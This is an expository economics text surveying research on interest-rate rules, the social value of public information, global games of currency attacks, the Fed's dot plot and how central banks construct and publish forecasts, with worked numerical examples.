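Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, made the more basic objection that Clarida and colleagues had used revised statistics that the Fed's policymakers did not have when they made their decisions. Using the forecasts that Fed staff had prepared for policy meetings between 1966 and 1995, he found that the Fed responded strongly to expected inflation both before and after 1979. The main difference between the two periods was its response to the *output gap*, the distance between actual output and what the economy could sustainably produce. In the 1970s officials greatly overestimated sustainable output.

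Suppose the Fed lowers its rate by half a point for each percentage point by which it believes output is below potential. If it puts the shortfall at 6 per cent when the true figure is 2, its rate is 2 points too low, however firmly it responds to inflation. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2002), Orphanides found that Taylor's rule, applied to the data published in the 1970s, would have produced rates close to those the Fed set. On this account, policymakers caused the inflation by misjudging the economy, and sunspots need not have played any part.

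Cochrane goes further and doubts that anyone can estimate k from data on an economy with determinacy. Suppose k is 1.5, and the Fed sets its rate one point above its rule, with half of that departure remaining each year. To stay on the one stable path, inflation must fall at once to one point below target, and then be half a point below in the second year. The policy rate is 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 per cent in the first year and 2.75 in the second. An economist sees the rate move by half a point for each point of inflation and estimates k as 0.5. A bank with k = 0.8 and departures of 0.3 and 0.15 points could produce the same figures. Determinacy depends on how the Fed would respond on the runaway paths, which never occur.

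Clarida and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming, in effect, that the Fed does not depart from its rule for long. Cochrane finds this hard to accept, since many commentators accused the Fed of doing so for years in the mid-2000s. He also doubts the size of their estimates, which imply that the Fed would respond to a 10-point rise in inflation by raising its rate by 21.5 to 31.3 points. Mavroeidis (2007), in *Testing for indeterminacy in U.S. monetary policy*, used methods that allow for weak identification and still found that k was below one before 1979. His evidence for later years was inconclusive, as he would expect if the Fed had followed the Taylor principle.

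In 2011, Coibion and Gorodnichenko offered a way to reconcile some of these results. Using the Fed staff's forecasts, as Orphanides had, they found that the Fed probably did follow the Taylor principle before 1979. But the principle is not enough to exclude self-fulfilling inflation when average inflation is high, because firms give more weight to future inflation in setting prices when they expect those prices to lose value quickly. The two economists estimated that self-fulfilling inflation was still possible in the 1970s, and that excluding it took both a change in the Fed's responses and lower average inflation.

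## Why a public forecast gets too much weight

A central bank can influence expectations through its published forecasts as well as its policy rule. A published forecast is a *public signal*, meaning that everyone sees it and knows that others see it too. People who want to act like everyone else have reason to follow it both because it may be accurate and because it helps them guess what others will do.

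### Guessing what others will guess

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will pick, knowing that they are guessing too. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, built a model of this contest. Each person chooses a number a, which should be close both to the true state of the economy, θ, and to the numbers other people choose. If r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching others, the best choice is

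a = (1 − r) × (expected θ) + r × (expected average choice).

Suppose a firm is deciding how much to raise its price. It loses money if the rise is out of line with costs across the economy, and it loses customers if the rise is out of line with competitors' prices. The central bank forecasts that costs will rise by 2 per cent, while the firm estimates 4 per cent from its own figures. If the two sources are equally precise, the firm's best estimate is 3 per cent.

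The firm's own best estimate is 3 per cent, so it expects its competitors' private figures to average 3. The competitors have also seen the bank's 2 per cent, so the firm expects their estimates to average 2.5. They reason the same way about one another, so the firm thinks they expect an average estimate of 2.25. Each further step halves the remaining distance to 2. If r is 0.5, the firm gives these estimates weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, starting with its own 3, and raises its price by about 2.67 per cent.

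In general, let A be the precision of the public signal and B the precision of each person's private information, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The weight on the public signal is

w = A/(A + B(1 − r)).

When A = B, w rises from one half at r = 0 to two thirds at r = 0.5 and 0.8 at r = 0.75, even though everyone in the model is rational and nobody overestimates the bank's accuracy.

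Private errors cancel out across many firms, so if the bank forecasts f, the average price rise is R(f) = wf + (1 − w)θ. The weight w is therefore also the slope of the feedback function. Suppose costs will rise by 3 per cent and the bank forecasts 2. With r = 0.75, prices rise by 2.2 per cent on average, and the bank seems to have missed by only 0.2 points. With r = 0, prices would have risen by 2.5 per cent. The more firms care about matching each other, the more accurate a mistaken forecast looks when checked against prices.

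Morris and Shin found that the effect reverses when people want to differ from one another, as drivers do when they avoid a busy road. People then give too much weight to their private information. If the wish to differ is as strong as the wish to be right, and the two signals are equally precise (A = B), the public signal gets a weight of one third.

### When a more precise signal does harm

Morris and Shin measured social loss as the average squared distance between people's choices and θ. Matching others does not count, because in their model one person's gain from it is another's loss. The loss is

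L = [A + B(1 − r)²]/[A + B(1 − r)]².

The table sets B = 1 and r = 0.75.

| Precision of the public signal (A) | Weight people give it | Weight that minimises the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

A poor public signal is worse than none. The loss rises until A reaches one eighth, then falls, returning to its starting level when A is one half. At that point people give the signal exactly twice the weight it should get, and the loss is the same as if they ignored it.

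Differentiating L with respect to A gives

dL/dA = [(2r − 1)(1 − r)B − A]/[A + B(1 − r)]³,

so a small increase in public precision raises the loss if

A/B < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The right-hand side is positive only if r is above one half, meaning that people care more about matching others than about being right. Greater private precision always lowers the loss, but it also makes the condition easier to meet. Morris and Shin therefore advised officials not to publish more to an already well-informed private sector unless they could be very precise.

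Morris and Shin gave examples of statistical agencies facing this choice. Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly ones was making financial markets too volatile. In Britain, commentators blamed flawed earnings data for unduly tight credit in the spring and summer of 1998. They added that if private information is costly to gather, people who give it less weight will gather less of it.

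The harm can be greater if society cares about the average choice instead of each person's. Private errors largely cancel out in an average, but everyone shares the error in the public signal. With 100 firms and equally precise signals, a weight of 1/101 on the public signal keeps the average choice closest to θ, but the firms in the example give it a weight of 0.8. Morris and Shin acknowledged that this case is too simple, because in practice private sources share some of their errors.

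### Svensson's reply

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on Morris and Shin's paper, accepted their mathematics but disputed its implications. More public precision can do harm only if the ratio of public to private precision is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression is never more than one eighth, its value at r = 0.75, so the public signal would have to be less than one eighth as precise as each person's private information. If a typical firm's error is one percentage point, the central bank's error would have to be more than 2.8 points.

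Svensson thought this extremely unlikely. Central banks spend far more on analysing the economy than any single firm does, and Christina and David Romer had found in 2000 that the Fed's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. He also compared publishing a signal with publishing nothing. Publishing lowers the loss if A is greater than B(2r − 1), which is always less than B, so a public signal as precise as private information is always better than none.

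Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in their reply of the same year, *Social Value of Public Information*, but noted that the threshold B(2r − 1) can still be high. If r is 0.95, the public signal must be at least 90 per cent as precise as private information to be better than no public signal. Svensson answered that a central bank never chooses between some public information and none, because some always exists.

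Their stronger argument concerned errors that the bank shares with the public. In the original model, each source's errors are independent. Morris and colleagues instead considered a case in which a flawed conventional wisdom has distorted every firm's private information, and the bank has two sources, only one of which has the same flaw. In their example, r = 0.5 and the two sources have errors of the same size. If the bank publishes its best estimate from both sources, the variance of its error is 0.5, half that of the independent source alone. But the loss is 0.39 when it uses both sources and 0.35 when it uses only the independent one, because the combined estimate contains an error that firms are already making. The result depends on the size of the shared flaw. If the flaw in the bank's source is half as large, which Svensson considered the more sensible benchmark, the loss from using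 both sources falls to 0.20.

Morris and colleagues also worried that a central bank that successfully shapes market opinion will see "merely its own reflection" when it looks to markets for information. Bernanke and Woodford had found a similar problem with basing policy on private forecasts.

Svensson's argument also doesn't consider that a central bank can act on its information as well as publish it. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, added policy actions to the model and found that they strengthened Morris and Shin's conclusion considerably. The example with A = B = 1 and r = 0.75 shows why. Suppose the bank offsets part of any change in θ, giving its signal the ideal weight of one half, while firms respond only to their private information. The loss is then 0.50, but it rises to 0.68 if the bank publishes its signal.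 The advantage of not publishing disappears if firms can work out the signal from the bank's actions, which is easy when the policy is a published interest rate.

The case against disclosure also weakens if matching others benefits society as well as the individual. When firms' prices are out of line with each other for no good reason, customers buy the wrong mix of goods. Svensson cited work by Christian Hellwig, and by George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan, in which more public information raises welfare for such reasons. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) found in a broad class of models that the wish to match others makes people respond more to public information and makes the economy as a whole more volatile. Whether people respond too much depends on how much coordination is worth to society.

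Svensson's argument is stronger for forecasts of a central bank's own interest rate, because the bank knows its intentions better than anyone else does. Morris and Shin had already made the same exception for intentions. They were more concerned about subjects on which central bankers have no clear advantage, such as the right level of share prices, because a mistaken remark would still influence everyone.

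### A currency attack with one outcome

So far the public signal has affected how far people's choices stray from the truth, but there has been only one equilibrium. A bank run or a currency crisis may have two, and a public signal can affect how many exist. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced *global games* in 1993 to study coordination when each player sees the situation with a slightly different error. Morris and Shin applied them to currency attacks in 1998.

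In a simplified version, many traders decide whether to attack a fixed exchange rate. An attack costs a trader c = 0.3 and pays 1 if the rate collapses. The rate's strength, θ, is the share of traders needed to break it, so a rate with θ = 0.5 collapses if at least half of them attack. If all the traders know θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone attacks and the rate collapses, and one in which nobody attacks.

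Suppose each trader has only a private estimate of θ, with a small error. A trader whose estimate is far below zero attacks whatever the others do, because the exchange rate will collapse anyway. A trader with a slightly higher estimate expects many others to have estimates low enough to make them attack, so she attacks too, and the same reasoning then applies to traders with successively higher estimates. Similarly, traders who think the exchange rate cannot be broken stay out, and so do those with slightly lower estimates. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and traders attack only if their estimates are below it.

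To find it, consider a trader whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff. She does not know whether her estimate is high or low compared with other people's, so she thinks any share of attackers between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely. If θ is 0.7, she gives a 30 per cent chance to at least 70 per cent attacking. Her expected gain of 0.3 then equals the cost. In general, the exchange rate collapses if its strength is below

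θ* = 1 − c.

Raising the cost of an attack from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers this threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, a definite prediction that one cannot derive from the version with two equilibria.

Beliefs still matter. When attacking costs 0.3, an exchange rate with a strength of 0.5 collapses only because traders expect each other to attack, and it would survive if nobody did. But fundamentals now determine those expectations, so a signal unrelated to fundamentals, such as a horoscope, cannot decide the outcome.

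A public signal can bring the second equilibrium back. Suppose the central bank publishes its own estimate of θ. A trader whose private estimate is below the published one now has reason to think that most other traders have higher estimates than hers, so she no longer considers every share of attackers equally likely. Hellwig analysed this case in 2002, and Angeletos and Iván Werning extended it in 2006. There is a single equilibrium, whatever estimate the bank publishes, only if

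A/√B ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.5.

If traders' private errors are typically 0.1, B = 100 and √B = 10. The equilibrium is then guaranteed to be unique only if the public estimate has a precision of at most about 25, which is a typical error of 0.2. If the bank's estimate is as good as the traders', A/√B is 10. With c = 0.5 and a published estimate of 0.5, the exchange rate collapses at almost any strength below 1 in one equilibrium and survives at almost any strength above 0 in another. Because A/√B depends on the square root of B, improving both kinds of information in the same proportion raises the ratio and makes multiple equilibria more likely.

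Angeletos and Werning pointed out that a market price can be the public signal. Traders act on their private information, so the price becomes a more precise signal as they become better informed. In their model, the price's precision rises faster than the square root of the precision of private information, so better private information eventually restores multiple equilibria instead of removing them.

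It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the 1998 model in a 2004 laboratory experiment. When everyone knew the exact strength of the exchange rate, players attacked somewhat more often than when each had a private estimate, but the outcomes were not noticeably harder to predict.

### How much weight people give it in the laboratory

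Camille Cornand and Heinemann measured the weights in Morris and Shin's model in an experiment published in 2014. Players received a public and a private signal of equal precision and earned more the closer their choices were to the true state and to each other. They gave more weight to the public signal than to the private one, as the theory predicts, but less than the equilibrium weight.

Participants' choices resembled those of people who think only a step or two ahead. In the price example with r = 0.75, a firm that assumes its competitors simply average their two signals, without trying to match anyone, should put a weight of 0.69 on the public signal, compared with 0.8 in equilibrium. This matters for the dispute with Svensson because, if everyone reasons only this far, more public precision always lowers the loss, however strong the wish to match others. Cornand and Heinemann concluded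 that public information does no harm at this depth of reasoning. Professional traders may think further ahead than students in a laboratory, so their weights could be closer to 0.8.

Cornand and Heinemann had earlier studied a different remedy in theory. They found that in some circumstances a central bank should make its information as precise as it can but give it to only part of the public. Those who receive it have less reason to overuse it because they know that others have not seen it. A central bank would find such a policy hard to defend to the people left out.

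### Markets that react less to news

Researchers cannot observe people's private signals outside the laboratory, so they look for indirect evidence. If people rely heavily on what a central bank has told them, other information should move their expectations less.

Michael Ehrmann, Gaetano Gaballo and colleagues tested this in 2019 by comparing several countries' experience with forward guidance, in which a central bank makes statements about its future policy rate. Government bond yields generally reacted less to economic news while guidance was in force, but they reacted more when the guidance named a date not far ahead. The economists explained this with a model in which traders learn from market prices. When the bank makes an announcement, traders rely less on their own information, so prices contain less of it. If the announcement is only slightly informative, traders can end up more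 uncertain and react more strongly to the next news. A sufficiently precise announcement reduces uncertainty.

To show that people give guidance too much weight, a researcher has to find that their forecasts were wrong in a predictable way. A weaker reaction to news is not enough by itself. If a bank has credibly said that it will keep its rate at zero for two years, this month's employment figures should matter less for the two-year yield.

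### Old dots

Engstrom (2026), in *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, looked for such errors in forecasts of the Fed's policy rate since the dot plot began. Engstrom, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, first found that at many horizons the dots had smaller errors than the average survey forecast, standard statistical models and several measures derived from market prices. Forecasters therefore have good reason to give the dots some weight, as Svensson's argument would suggest.

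But the Fed publishes the dots only once a quarter, and they become less accurate as news arrives. Engstrom's test compares today's private forecast with the previous quarter's dots. Suppose the last median dot was 3 per cent and forecasters have since moved to 3.5. If they have used the news efficiently, the actual rate should be above 3.5 about as often as below it. Engstrom found that forecasters tended to move in the right direction but not far enough, so the actual rate tended to end up further from the old dots than their forecasts were. The pattern was clear in surveys and weaker in market prices, and it remained after he controlled for economic conditions and for the premium investors demand for risk.

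The most damaging example followed the Fed's dot plot of December 2021, whose median projection for the policy rate at the end of 2022 was about 0.9 per cent. By early 2022, inflation figures and the Fed's statements indicated that rates would rise much faster. Engstrom found that surveys and market rates moved away from the December projections only gradually. The Fed ended 2022 with a target range of 4.25–4.5 per cent.

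Martinez and Sinclair (2025), in *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand*, assumed the same behaviour in their model, with investors relying on the last published projections until new ones appear. They pointed out that the Fed encouraged this. In February 2024 Jerome Powell, then its chair, referred people to the previous projections as good evidence of policymakers' views, while noting that they were already one meeting old. The model predicts larger market surprises at meetings with new projections, and they found surprises two to three times as large at those meetings. This is weak evidence of anchoring, because new projections would cause larger surprises even if nobody had relied on the old ones.

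The average forecast might lag only because each forecaster sees a different part of the news, as with Coibion and Gorodnichenko's evidence on inflation. That explanation is less convincing for early 2022, when most of the important news was public.

A more serious alternative is that forecasters are slow to react to everything, including the dots. In the Chicago Fed's *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026), D'Amico, King and Torralba estimate that when the median dot is a quarter of a point higher than investors expected, market rates make only about a fifth of their adjustment that day. Rates keep rising for about two quarters, until they are roughly 0.18 points higher, and the dots settle at about the same level. Investors thus appear to give new dots too little weight at first, whereas Engstrom found that forecasters give old dots too much. Slow revision of beliefs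 could produce both results, although the estimates of the later movements are very uncertain. Engstrom partly accounted for this possibility. He found that the gap from the old dots helped predict survey forecasters' errors even after allowing for their tendency to revise too little.

If old dots slow changes in expectations, the Fed could publish new ones more often. Ahmad, Loa and colleagues (2026) report in *Hutchins Roundup* that Engstrom thinks this might reduce the problem but could also add noise or make markets too confident about future policy. Dropping the dot plot would remove the old figures that forecasters rely on too much, but it would also deprive them of a forecast that has outperformed most others.

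## How central banks make projections and who follows them

Most central banks publish one set of projections, which staff economists prepare and policymakers may change, while the Fed publishes a separate dot for each policymaker. Outsiders can learn different things from a bank's projections depending on how it produced them, and especially on the interest rates it assumed.

### From a model to a published number

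*Central Bank Forecasting* (Binder and Sekkel, 2023) surveys the Fed, the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada. At each bank, staff feed a great deal of data into several models and adjust the results by judgement. Suppose the main model puts next year's inflation at 2.4 per cent, but an energy specialist knows that household gas bills will rise in April, which the model does not take into account. The specialist adds 0.3 percentage points, and staff present a forecast of 2.7 per cent to the policymakers.

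The banks differ in whose forecast the public sees. The Bank of England publishes the view of its Monetary Policy Committee but no separate staff forecast, so outsiders cannot tell how much the committee changed the staff's numbers. At the ECB, staff publish the projections, and the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, does not endorse them. The Fed's staff prepare a forecast before each of the eight yearly policy meetings and keep it confidential for five years, while its policymakers publish their own forecasts.

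Christina and David Romer compared the forecasts of the Fed's policymakers and staff for 1979 to 2001 and found that the policymakers' had added no useful information to the staff's. Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent replied that policymakers may be describing a bad case they want to guard against. Some policymakers may also forecast to persuade. One study found that nonvoting Fed policymakers who wanted higher interest rates tended to predict higher inflation than their colleagues.

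Some banks also publish a band around the central figure to show how uncertain it is. From 1993 to 1996 the Bank of England based its band on its forecasting errors over the previous ten years. Its economists thought readers still paid too much attention to the central line, so it switched to a *fan chart*, which shows the probabilities the committee gives to different rates of inflation. Malte Knüppel and Guido Schultefrankenfeld examined such forecasts from the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Hungary and Brazil and found that the bands tended to be too wide for the near future and too narrow for later years.

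### Which interest rate to assume

An inflation forecast for two years ahead depends on what happens to interest rates in the meantime. Suppose the policy rate is 4 per cent, investors expect it to fall to 3, and the bank privately expects to cut it to 3.5. The bank can base its forecast on any of the three:

- *A constant rate* of 4 per cent is simple and gives away nothing about the bank's plans. But the forecast then describes a policy that nobody expects.
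- *The market path*, which falls to 3 per cent, also keeps the bank's plans private. If the resulting inflation forecast is above target, investors can infer that the bank thinks they expect too many cuts.
- *The bank's own path*, which falls to 3.5 per cent, makes the forecast a description of what the bank expects to happen. But if the bank publishes the path, people may take it for a promise.

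The Fed and most other central banks long avoided publishing their own paths because they feared this last misunderstanding. New Zealand was the first to publish one, according to *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections* (Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen, 2020). Sweden's Riksbank tried all three methods within a few years, according to *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?* (Hubert, 2011).

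| Central bank | Interest rates assumed in its projections | First published its own path |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Its own path | 1997 |
| Norway | Its own path | 2005 |
| Sweden | Constant until October 2005, then the market path, then its own from February 2007 | 2007 |
| Bank of England | Constant from 1993, with a second forecast on the market path from 1998 | Had not done so by 2024 |
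| Federal Reserve | The policy each policymaker thinks appropriate | 2012, as dots |

The Bank of Canada takes a middle course. It assumes its own path but, at least when Hubert was writing, did not publish it.

Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld found that the Bank of England's forecasts were about equally accurate whichever interest rate assumption it used, probably because interest rates affect inflation slowly, so different assumptions about next year's rate change the forecast of next year's inflation very little. The choice of assumption has more effect on what readers can infer from the forecasts.

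### Why the forecast so often returns to target

A central bank that bases its projections on its own planned path for the policy rate chooses that path and the inflation forecast together. Suppose the inflation target is 2 per cent, inflation will be 3 per cent in two years if the policy rate stays at 4 per cent, and each point added to the rate lowers inflation by one point over that time. The bank plans to raise the rate to 5 per cent and publishes an inflation forecast of 2 per cent. If bad news then raises the outlook for inflation by half a point, the bank plans a rate of 5.5 per cent and still forecasts 2.

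The two-year forecast therefore equals the target almost by construction, and the new information is in the interest-rate path. The Fed's projections of September 2026, which show inflation back on target in 2029, follow the same pattern. Such a forecast shows that the bank intends to bring inflation down and believes its instrument is strong enough, but it is poor evidence that inflation will fall.

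If the bank assumes a constant interest rate or the market path, its forecast can differ from the target, and the public can learn from the size of the gap. In the example, people can infer from a forecast of 3 per cent at a constant rate that the bank will probably have to raise its rate.

### One interest-rate path, several inflation forecasts

In *Are Central Banks' Projections Meaningful?* (2011), Jordi Galí showed that a single interest-rate path can be consistent with several different forecasts of inflation and output.

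In the two-equation model from the section on interest-rate rules, suppose the bank's projection assumes a policy rate of 3 per cent in every year. Lenders must then expect inflation to be on its 2 per cent target from next year onwards, but the model does not determine inflation this year.

A forecaster can arrive at a single forecast by assuming that the bank follows a rule, with k = 1.5, and departs from it whenever the assumed interest-rate path requires. If there are no departures, inflation is 2 per cent this year and in every later year. If people instead expect the bank to set its rate 1.5 points below the rule this year only, inflation is 3 per cent this year and 2 per cent afterwards. The rule would then give a rate of 4.5 per cent this year, and the departure brings it down to 3 per cent. Both forecasts have the same interest rates, and both satisfy rational expectations.

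Galí compared three ways of constructing a projection in more realistic models, where prices adjust slowly. All three gave the same interest rate path but different paths for inflation and output, so he concluded that such projections may not mean very much. To interpret one, a reader would also have to know how the bank would act if inflation differed from the projection.

Galí's objection applies to models in which inflation depends on expectations, but not to those in which it depends on past inflation. Central banks use both kinds and add judgement to both, so it is unclear how much the problem distorts their published projections.

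### How to score a forecast that changes policy

Suppose a central bank forecasts inflation of 3 per cent, assuming its interest rate will stay constant. It then raises the rate, and inflation is 2.5 per cent. The forecaster may have made a mistake, or the rate rise may have lowered inflation. If economists estimate that the rise lowered inflation by 0.4 points, inflation would otherwise have been 2.9 per cent, and the forecast was wrong by only 0.1 points. But this calculation depends on a model of how interest rates affect inflation, which may be wrong.

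Hubert avoided the problem by scoring only forecasts for the next four quarters. Economists usually think that a change in interest rates mainly affects inflation after 18 to 24 months, so policy has little time to change the outcome. This method works for comparing forecasters, but it leaves out the longer horizons that matter most for policy.

The bank can also ask its forecaster to predict what will happen, including how the bank will react. Researchers could then apply the usual test, which Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz introduced in 1969. They plot each outcome against its forecast and fit a line, which should have a slope of one and pass through the origin if the forecaster has used all the available information. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, prove that the best possible forecaster can fail this test.

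Suppose inflation will be 5 per cent if the policymaker does nothing, and the target is 2. The policymaker takes the published forecast f at face value and lowers inflation by x points for each point by which f exceeds the target:

R(f) = 5 − x(f − 2).

If the forecaster knows that x is 1, the self-confirming forecast is 3.5. Now suppose the forecaster thinks the policymaker is equally likely to do nothing (x = 0) or react strongly (x = 2).

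| Published forecast | Inflation if x = 0 | Inflation if x = 2 | Average inflation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 3.2 | 5 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.80 |

A forecast of 3.5 is right on average, but 3.2 has the smallest expected squared error, because the outcome depends more on the policymaker's unpredictable reaction when the forecast is further from the target. A forecaster who cares about accuracy therefore moves the forecast towards the target, which makes it 0.6 points too low on average. If inflation would otherwise be −1 per cent, the best forecast is 0.8 and the average outcome is 0.2, so the forecast is 0.6 points too high. A line through the two cases, with the average outcome plotted against the forecast, has a slope of 1.5 instead of one.

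A researcher who ran the usual test would wrongly conclude that this forecaster had ignored information or minded errors in one direction more than in the other. The bias arises only when there is feedback and the forecaster is uncertain about it. If the forecaster knew x exactly, the best forecast would be unbiased.

The slope also depends on how well the policymaker understands the forecaster. So far she has taken the forecast at face value. If she knows that the forecaster shades it, she can work out what inflation would otherwise be and react to that. In one of Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's cases, where x has an average of 0.98 and a variance of 0.1, the slope is 1.05 if she takes the forecast at face value and −0.22 if she reacts to what inflation would otherwise be. In the latter case she offsets nearly all of any deviation from the target, so average inflation hardly varies. If x averages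 exactly one, inflation averages 2 per cent whatever the forecast, and the slope is zero.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare this with the Fed staff's inflation forecasts for four quarters ahead, from 1974 to 2016, using ten-year windows. The slope was close to one from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and again at the end of the 1990s. It fell below zero by the mid-2000s and was later indistinguishable from zero. Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan found that the staff forecast too little inflation in the 1970s and too much in the 1980s, so a test on the whole period missed the bias.

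The model can produce both patterns, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu do not claim that feedback is the only cause. Hubert's argument about timing is a reason for caution. If interest rates take 18 months or more to affect inflation, feedback should be weak at the four-quarter horizon of their evidence. Feedback could still work faster if firms change prices as soon as they expect the Fed to act. The staff also start from an assumed interest-rate path, although they choose it with economic conditions in mind and adjust the final figures by judgement.

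### Bernanke's review of the Bank of England

British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, far above what the Bank of England had forecast a year earlier. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, to review its forecasting. In April 2024 he reported that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and private forecasters.

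Bernanke made 12 recommendations. He found the Bank's software outdated and its main model seriously deficient, and wanted both overhauled. He also wanted the committee to rely less on its central forecast, because that forecast assumed the market's interest-rate path even when the committee disagreed with it. He thought the fan charts conveyed little to the public and that the Bank should replace them with *scenarios*, which show what would happen to inflation, and how policy might respond, if an important assumption proved wrong. He left it to the Bank to consider later whether the committee should publish its own interest-rate path.

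The Bank said it would act on all 12 recommendations. In November 2024 it set out three cases for how long high inflation might persist, and in May 2025 it published two worked scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. From November 2025 its minutes included a short statement by each committee member.

Scenarios partly address Galí's objection, since readers learn something about how the bank would act if the main forecast failed. They also make forecasts easier to score, much as separate Covid forecasts with and without social distancing would have done. But if a bank publishes three scenarios without stating how likely each is, one of them will often look right afterwards.

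### Accuracy or signals

People might follow a central bank because it forecasts better than they do. In the study that Svensson cited in defence of publishing forecasts, the Romers found that the Fed staff's inflation forecasts had average squared errors about 25 per cent smaller than those of commercial forecasters. Someone who had seen both should have given the commercial ones very little weight. But Binder and Sekkel cite a 2020 study by Lukas Hoesch and colleagues, which found that the Fed's advantage had disappeared in recent years for every variable and horizon studied.

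People might also follow the bank's forecast because it reveals something about the bank's intentions. A bank that forecasts inflation of 2.5 per cent in two years, when the target is 2, may be telling the public that it is in no hurry to raise interest rates. The forecast would then be worth following even if it were no more accurate than anyone else's.

Hubert set out to tell these explanations apart. In his 2011 working paper he used data from 1999 to 2007 for Sweden, Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, whose central banks published their forecasts promptly. He compared them with the average forecast in a regular survey of private economists, and estimated

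P = a + b·C₋₁ + c·P₋₁ + d·news,

where P is this quarter's private forecast, and C₋₁ and P₋₁ are last quarter's central bank and private forecasts for the same future date. "News" is the difference between the latest figures and what forecasters had expected. If b is positive, the private forecasters moved towards the bank's earlier forecast, beyond what their own earlier view and the news can explain.

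In that version, the central banks of Sweden, Britain and Japan influenced private inflation forecasts, and there was no sign that private forecasts influenced the banks. Only Sweden's Riksbank predicted inflation better than private economists did. The published version, *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?* (Hubert, 2015), reported that central banks influenced private forecasts in all five countries and concluded that this influence did not come from better forecasting.

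This fits Muth's view of public predictions, since a central bank's plans are inside information. But Hubert's test does not show directly that private forecasters read the bank's figures as signals. If they react to economic news more slowly than the bank does, the bank's forecast from last quarter will predict their next revision even if none of them has looked at it. His measure of news removes some of this effect, but it covers only the latest surprise in the variable being forecast.

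Other evidence suggests that people use inflation projections to learn about policy. Monica Jain and Christopher Sutherland studied 23 countries and found that when central banks published inflation projections, private forecasts of *interest rates* became more accurate and closer to one another. Published interest-rate paths had neither effect. Gisle Natvik and colleagues found that publishing an interest-rate path reduced investors' forecast errors in Sweden but not in Norway.

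### How far markets move towards the dots

D'Amico, King and Torralba estimated that market rates moved by a fifth of the surprise in the median dot on the day of its release. If investors treated the dots as promises, rates would match the surprise in full. Their study, also issued as a New York Fed staff report, used surveys that asked investors before each release what the median dot would be. The estimate was the same when they looked only at the half hour around the release, which excludes the chair's press conference.

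The Chicago Fed study also examined what investors learned from the dots. A higher dot can mean that a policymaker expects a stronger economy, or that they would set a higher rate in the same economy. Outsiders cannot check directly which it is, because they cannot match a dot to the same policymaker's inflation forecast. The study therefore estimated the market's reaction to the dots with and without accounting for surprises in the Fed's growth and inflation projections. Accounting for them reduced the effect of the dots only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.20 of the surprise. This suggests that investors learned mostly about how the Fed would behave, and less about where the economy was going.

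For a date one year ahead, the market then closes about 27 per cent of the gap in the next quarter and the policymakers close about 10 per cent, though the policymakers' figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This does not prove that the dots cause the later change in interest rates, because the policymakers may have had good reasons to expect higher rates, which investors came to see for themselves. Forecasters also rely too heavily on old dots, so the dots' influence does not mean that investors keep up with events.

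### Projections in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can switch projections on and off while keeping the economy the same. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen divided 168 students into 24 groups of seven. Each group completed two runs of 30 periods, and in every period each student forecast the next period's inflation and output gap. A computer fed the group's median forecasts into a small model of the economy, in which the central bank raised its rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. Each percentage point of error in a forecast halved the student's score for that forecast.

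All the students saw the model's equations, so in theory they could have worked out the rational forecast without help. Six groups had no projections. The other 18 were split equally between three kinds:

- *Interest-rate projections*, calculated on the assumption that everyone has rational expectations. These helped when shocks to the economy were small. When shocks were larger, students went back to extrapolating from the past.
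- *Inflation and output projections*, calculated on the same assumption. Students' forecasts became consistently more accurate and closer to each other.
- *Inflation and output projections that assumed people look backwards*. These led to larger errors in forecasting inflation, more disagreement and more variable inflation.

The last result is a clear case of feedback. Earlier experiments had suggested that a backward-looking model would describe students better, so the researchers expected its projections to be more credible. Many students copied the projections, and others forecast even higher inflation because they expected the rest to copy them. The projections thus encouraged the behaviour they were based on. The rational projections were based on an inaccurate assumption about the students, but they brought the students' behaviour closer to that assumption.

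The projections' credibility varied in the same way. After recent errors by the central bank, students were less likely to use its interest-rate or backward-looking projections. Errors in its rational inflation and output projections did not noticeably affect whether students used them.

Ahrens, Lustenhouwer and Tettamanzi (2018), in *The Stabilizing Role of Forward Guidance*, had a participant act as the central bank forecaster. In most groups of seven, six participants played private forecasters, who knew only roughly how the economy worked. The seventh knew more and published an inflation projection each period before the others made their forecasts. Each version of the experiment had six economies. Private forecasters earned 100 points for a perfect forecast and 50 for one that was off by one percentage point.

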